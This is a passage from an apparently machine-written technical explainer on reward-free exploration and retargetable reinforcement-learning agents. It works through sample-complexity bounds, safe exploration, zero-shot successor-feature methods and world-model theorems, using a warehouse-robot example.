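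On simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, the method reportedly needs considerably less data than other exploration methods. All of these methods explore without a reward, so the result shows that the choice of exploration strategy matters, but it does not measure how much data the agent would have saved by knowing its task.

### Exploring under a safety limit

In many real environments, an agent can't safely try everything. A robot that must cover a whole building may fall down the stairs, and a self-driving car can't safely cause collisions to learn about them. One might expect safety limits to make reward-free exploration require many more samples, because they rule out some of the visits that coverage requires.

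Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) proved in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* that, in tabular and low-rank MDPs, safe reward-free exploration needs no more episodes than earlier unconstrained methods, up to constant factors. The agent knows a cost function, and its policy must, with high probability, keep the expected cost of every exploration episode below a limit. After exploring, it can plan for any reward together with a new safety limit.

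The result depends on having a policy that the engineers already know to be safe by some margin. Without one, an agent that knows nothing about its environment can't avoid unsafe actions. Such policies often exist, for example from hand-written driving rules or from imitating human experts.

The robot starts with the safe policy and small random deviations from it. From the data, it estimates the expected cost of other policies and adds a margin for its uncertainty. It may use any policy whose estimate plus margin stays below the limit. Among these, it picks the one it is most uncertain about, so the set of permitted policies grows as it learns.

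It can learn about risky policies too, by mixing them with the safe one. Suppose the limit is an expected 0.1 breakages per run, the safe policy causes 0.04, and a route through the glass store causes 0.64. If the robot takes that route in one run out of ten, the expected number is

0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.1,

which is just within the limit. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, the uncertainty about such a mixture is at least a tenth of the uncertainty about the risky route. If the robot becomes nearly certain about every permitted mixture, it therefore can't remain very uncertain about the route itself.

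If the safe policy caused 0.09 breakages, the robot could take the risky route in only about one run in 55, so it would collect data there more than five times as slowly. A comparison up to constant factors does not show this slowdown if it treats the safety margin as a constant.

The constraint in this example is weak because it limits only a policy's average cost, so the robot may take a route that usually breaks something if it does so rarely enough. The limit must also be above zero, because the safe policy's average cost must be below it by some margin. The theorem is therefore better suited to costs that an operator can average over many runs, such as power consumption in a mobile phone network, than to accidents that must never happen.

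## What do the bounds imply for the cost of building retargetable agents?

A retargetable agent can take on a new reward and pursue it well without new experience of its environment. Reward-free exploration produces such an agent. The alternative is to train a separate agent for each task. In tabular environments, the proven rates imply that separate training needs fewer samples until the number of tasks approaches the number of states. When known features describe the dynamics, a single reward-free exploration can need fewer samples once there are about as many tasks as steps in an episode.

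### A budget for one warehouse

Suppose the delivery robot moves to a warehouse with 1,000 locations. It has four moves, a run lasts 10 moves, and a policy may lose at most half a point out of 10. Without constants and logarithms, one known errand takes

SAH³/ε² = 1,000 × 4 × 10³ / 0.5² = 16 million episodes,

or about half a year at one episode per second. Preparing for every errand takes S times as many, which is 16 billion episodes, or about 500 years.

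If the robot has k errands, the engineer can run learning separately for each one or run a single reward-free exploration that covers any errand. The two approaches need the same number of samples when k equals S, which is 1,000 here. Steier gives the same crossover point and recommends reward-free exploration when an agent will face many rewards or when its reward will change during deployment.

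A third option is to explore once for a limited list of errands. Zhang and colleagues' published bound for UCBZERO, SAH⁵/ε², gives 1.6 billion episodes here, so exploring once would take fewer episodes than learning each errand separately if the list had more than H² = 100 errands. But the bound's proof is flawed, and repairing it raises the figure to 1.6 trillion. Ridel and Cohen's bound has no such problem, but at this accuracy its burn-in term, S²AH⁴/ε, comes to 80 billion episodes, while the main term is only 16 million. As in the smaller building, a robot with a hidden list should do better by preparing for every possible errand.

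| Way of serving k errands | Episodes | Cheaper than separate runs above |
|---|---|---|
| separate learning runs | 16 million × k | – |
| one exploration, list visible beforehand (Chen and Zhang) | 16 million × log k | a few errands |
| one exploration, hidden list (UCBZERO as published) | 1.6 billion | 100 errands, but the proof contains an error |
| one exploration, hidden list (Ridel and Cohen) | 80 billion | 5,000 errands |
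| one exploration for every errand (RF-Express) | 16 billion | 1,000 errands |

For 1,000 errands, showing the robot the list before it explores reduces the bound to about 110 million episodes, less than a hundredth of the other valid bounds. Hiding the list matters less when the required accuracy is very high. Ridel and Cohen's method breaks even at about 1 + SHε errands, which falls to about 100 when ε is 0.01.

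These break-even points compare theoretical guarantees rather than measured sample counts, and even that comparison is rough. If all k errands must succeed together with probability 95 per cent, each separate run needs a lower failure probability. Including the failure-probability terms lowers the break-even point for full reward-free exploration from 1,000 errands to about 130. Including the logarithm that multiplies S in some of the exact bounds would raise it again.

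The comparison also assumes that the robot discards its data after each errand. If it kept the data, later errands would probably need fewer new episodes, and separate training would require fewer episodes than reward-free exploration up to a larger number of errands. None of these theorems gives the size of that reduction.

An engineer who can't predict how many errands will come can use a rule from the ski-rental problem, a standard puzzle about when to stop renting and buy. The engineer trains for each errand separately until the total reaches 16 billion episodes, and only then runs reward-free exploration. At these rates, this never takes more than twice as many episodes as the better choice in hindsight.

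The break-even point depends heavily on the structure of the environment. In linear MDPs, the best known reward-free rate is H times the single-reward rate, so exploring for every linear reward breaks even after at most about 10 errands, regardless of the number of features. If the features describe only the values, the number of episodes can grow exponentially with H, and no realistic number of errands would justify exploring for every reward.

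### What the episode count leaves out

The bounds don't include computation. In the warehouse this hardly matters, because the Bellman recursion takes H × S × A × S = 40 million multiplications per errand, which a laptop can do in under a second. But the number of multiplications grows with the square of the number of states. For general classes of value functions, the search RFOLIVE requires is infeasible.

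The bounds also assume that the engineer states the new reward correctly. If the stated reward differs from the intended one by up to η at each step, the total reward calculated for any policy can be off by up to Hη, and the robot can lose up to 2Hη points on top of ε. With η = 0.05, that is 1 point, twice the tolerance that the 16 billion episodes were meant to guarantee. More exploration does not reduce this loss.

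The environment must also stay the same. Suppose a warehouse refit changes where one move in a hundred ends. This can shift a policy's expected total by up to 0.45 points, and a policy planned from the old data can lose up to twice that. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) points out that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to a new goal. For instance, a robot may know that wet floors and warning signs always appear together without knowing which causes which. It can still plan any errand, but it can't predict what happens if someone takes the signs away.

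The tabular bounds also leave out the samples needed to learn what the states are. A robot that navigates by camera, for example, must first learn which images show the same place. If every image comes from exactly one of m hidden states, results surveyed by Steier show that the number of episodes can be polynomial in m, regardless of how many images are possible. If the images leave the robot's location uncertain, the number of samples can grow exponentially without further assumptions.

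Finally, the warehouse may already have years of logs. Theorists use a concentrability coefficient to measure how well such data suit a new errand. It compares how often the desired policy visits each place with how often that place appears in the data. Steier notes that learning from existing data is almost as efficient as active exploration when the coefficient is near 1, but needs an enormous dataset when it is 10,000. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, argues that real datasets tend to be small and homogeneous, and that some applications have none.

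### Replacing planning with a learned map

The robot in the theorems receives its reward and then plans. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent must act on a new reward at once, without planning or further training. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) excludes planning because planning creates behaviour that the agent's learned representation did not already contain. In effect, the agent learns a map from rewards to policies in advance.

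Successor features are one way to build such a map. Suppose every reward is a weighted sum of known features of each step, such as delivering a parcel or crossing the forklift lane. The successor features of a policy are the totals it can expect for each feature, with later steps counting less. If r = φ · w, where φ is the feature vector and w the weights, then the value of the policy is

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w,

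where ψ(s, a) is the vector of expected totals after taking action a in state s.

Suppose one policy delivers 4 parcels and crosses the lane 3 times on average, while another delivers 2 parcels and never crosses it. If a parcel earns 1 point and a crossing loses 0.2, the policies are worth 3.4 and 2 points. If a crossing loses 1 point, they are worth 1 and 2. The robot can switch to the better policy without simulating any moves.

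An agent with a library of such policies can also combine them by taking, in each state, the action with the highest value under any of them. If the values are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every policy in the library. But searching the library takes longer as it grows, and the library may contain no policy suited to an unusual reward. Universal successor features avoid the search by training a network that takes w as an input and returns the successor features of the best policy for those weights.

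Forward-backward representations, which Armengol Urpí and colleagues used for exploration, work similarly but don't need features chosen in advance. They replace w with a short vector z computed from the reward. Training uses artificial rewards or randomly drawn vectors z that stand in for future tasks. Di Ventura and colleagues argue that a method that never uses rewards in training must search through its policies to guarantee an optimal one.

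Zero-shot methods give up several parts of the reward-free guarantee. Most recent work starts from an existing dataset, so it leaves out the number of samples exploration needs, which the theorems bound. The error bounds that Di Ventura and colleagues assemble also have a different form. The one for a library of successor features limits the loss but doesn't give the number of episodes to collect. The loss is at most a weighted sum of three errors: how far the new weights are from the nearest ones in the library, how badly the features fit the reward, and how inaccurate the learned successor features are.

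The weight on the misfit between features and reward is 2/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, which corresponds to a horizon of about 10 steps, a misfit of 0.05 per step can reduce the agent's return by a full point. Misstating the reward by 0.05 can reduce it by the same amount, since in both cases the agent optimises a slightly different reward from the intended one. Di Ventura and colleagues computed every error exactly in a small grid world with 104 locations. The methods' errors came from different sources, but their total errors were of comparable size.

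The guarantee also no longer covers every reward. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, explains that a vector z of limited length must encode some different rewards identically. In the warehouse, a reward that depends on location consists of 1,000 numbers. If z has 100 entries and is a linear function of the reward, there are at least 900 independent ways to change the reward without changing z. An adversary could choose an errand that the robot can't distinguish from having no errand. Forward-backward representations can represent any reward in theory, but by linear algebra, an exact representation of a finite environment needs as many dimensions as there are states.

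The agent can still aim for good average performance. Ollivier shows that when several rewards share a code, the best policy for that code is optimal for their average, weighted by how likely each reward is. If shelf 12 and shelf 14 share a code and are equally likely to be the goal, the robot trains for a reward of half a point at each, and may always go to the nearer one. Like the theorems, this approach assumes that the agent receives a fully specified reward.

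### Must a retargetable agent know its environment?

Work on reward-free exploration shows that an accurate model of the environment is enough to plan for any reward. Richens and colleagues proved a kind of converse. If an agent can achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals, anyone who can query it can recover an approximate model of the environment from its behaviour.

Their environments are finite, fully observed and unchanging, with at least two actions and a way to reach every state from every other. The agent is deterministic and receives goals that consist of up to n subgoals in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. On every goal, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable, where δ now stands for a failure rate. The transition probability P recovered from its choices is then off by at most

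√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which alternative its first action commits it to. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives a particularly simple version. Suppose a move from the loading bay reaches the lift with probability 0.7. An optimal robot would attempt three successes in a row (probability 0.343) rather than a single failure (0.3), but would attempt a single failure rather than four successes in a row (0.240). An observer who sees only these two choices can conclude that the probability of reaching the lift is between 0.68 and 0.72.

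Richens and colleagues conclude that any training method that produces a general agent of this kind must also make it learn a model of the world. They add that training on some sets of simple tasks could therefore give the agent the knowledge it needs for all other tasks.

Their formula can be used to estimate how much experience that knowledge represents, although they don't do this. For n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error bound equals the standard error of an average over 45 direct trials. An agent competent at this depth therefore knows roughly as much as it would learn by trying every move in every location 45 times. Preparing for every reward takes far more trials if a move can end in any of the warehouse's 1,000 locations with equal probability. Estimating that distribution to within 0.05 in total variation takes about 64,000 trials, which corresponds to goals with more than 140,000 subgoals.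 So an agent can be competent at a great many goals and still be unprepared for some rewards.

Nayebi (2026) notes in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that the proof also needs many goals, on the order of nS²A. For the warehouse with n = 101, that is about 400 million, far more than the 1,000 errands at which reward-free exploration breaks even, though the proof's goals are simple and closely related.

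Several papers have examined whether the theorem's conditions are realistic. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, proved that an imperfect deterministic agent that considers only its current state and goal can't keep its failure rate under any fixed limit below 1 at every goal depth. If it is 1 per cent worse than the best policy at one subgoal, its success relative to that policy falls to about 37 per cent on a goal that repeats the subgoal 100 times. The theorem still holds for a fixed depth, but this result undermines the idea that such an agent could reveal an arbitrarily accurate model through ever longer goals. Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, which allows for an agent that knows some parts of its environment well and others badly. Their algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input, so it can check an agent in a known environment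 but can't discover the dynamics of an unknown one.

Uniform competence may not be necessary, however. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Although the agents failed completely at some goals, the average error of the recovered model fell as they became competent at deeper goals. Nayebi proved a corresponding theorem for agents whose failure rate is low on average, including agents that randomise their actions. The theorem's conclusion is also narrower, since it implies that an agent has to learn only the distinctions that its tasks test.

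In partially observed environments, whether an agent's competence reveals the underlying dynamics depends on how its goals are stated. Nayebi explains that it need not reveal them. Cifuentes proved that the model remains recoverable when the agent sees only imperfect observations, but he states goals in terms of the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. He acknowledges that goals stated in terms of observations would not require the same knowledge. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) raises another limitation of earlier theorems, that they give the agent an explicit label for its task, and studies agents that have to work out their situation from their own history.

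The goals also have no deadline, and Cifuentes warns that his result for partially observed environments might fail if slow success counted for less. The lack of a deadline makes these theorems hard to combine with the sample bounds, in which every episode ends after H steps. For example, a robot with 10 moves per episode can't try the same move 50 times in one episode. The theorem also shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

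### A tax or a saving?

Training an agent for every possible task seems wasteful if the product will only ever do one. By the worst-case rate, a robot that will only carry parcels to one door needs 16 million episodes, and preparing it for every other errand multiplies that by 1,000 without improving its deliveries. The gap can be even wider in a favourable environment, because a robot that knows its job can ignore most of the building. Developers who pay for every episode would probably prefer narrow agents in such cases, but this is an inference from the rates, and none of these papers studies what developers do.

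A reusable product can use the same exploration for every errand. Each new errand then needs planning but no new episodes, so general exploration takes fewer episodes overall once the number of errands passes the break-even point. Many products with a single purpose also go through dozens of reward functions before engineers are satisfied. With fifty revisions, retraining would still take fewer episodes in the tabular warehouse, at 800 million against 16 billion for general exploration. In a linear MDP with 10-step episodes, general exploration would take fewer, because it breaks even after about 10 reward functions.

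Which description fits depends on how many tasks share one environment, and the number of customers can be a poor guide to that. A manufacturer that sells robots to 1,000 warehouses, each with its own layout and one errand, has 1,000 environments with one task each. The theorems provide no way to transfer experience between buildings, so every robot would need to do the full reward-free exploration in its own warehouse. A company whose software agent works in the same program for all its customers could explore that program once and give every copy the same model.

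The episode count also leaves out the benefit of being able to change an agent's objective after deployment. If a robot's reward turns out to be badly chosen, a retargetable robot can switch to a corrected reward immediately, while a single-purpose robot may need another 16 million episodes. An operator for whom that delay would be dangerous might reasonably accept the extra episodes needed to train a retargetable agent, even with only one task in mind.
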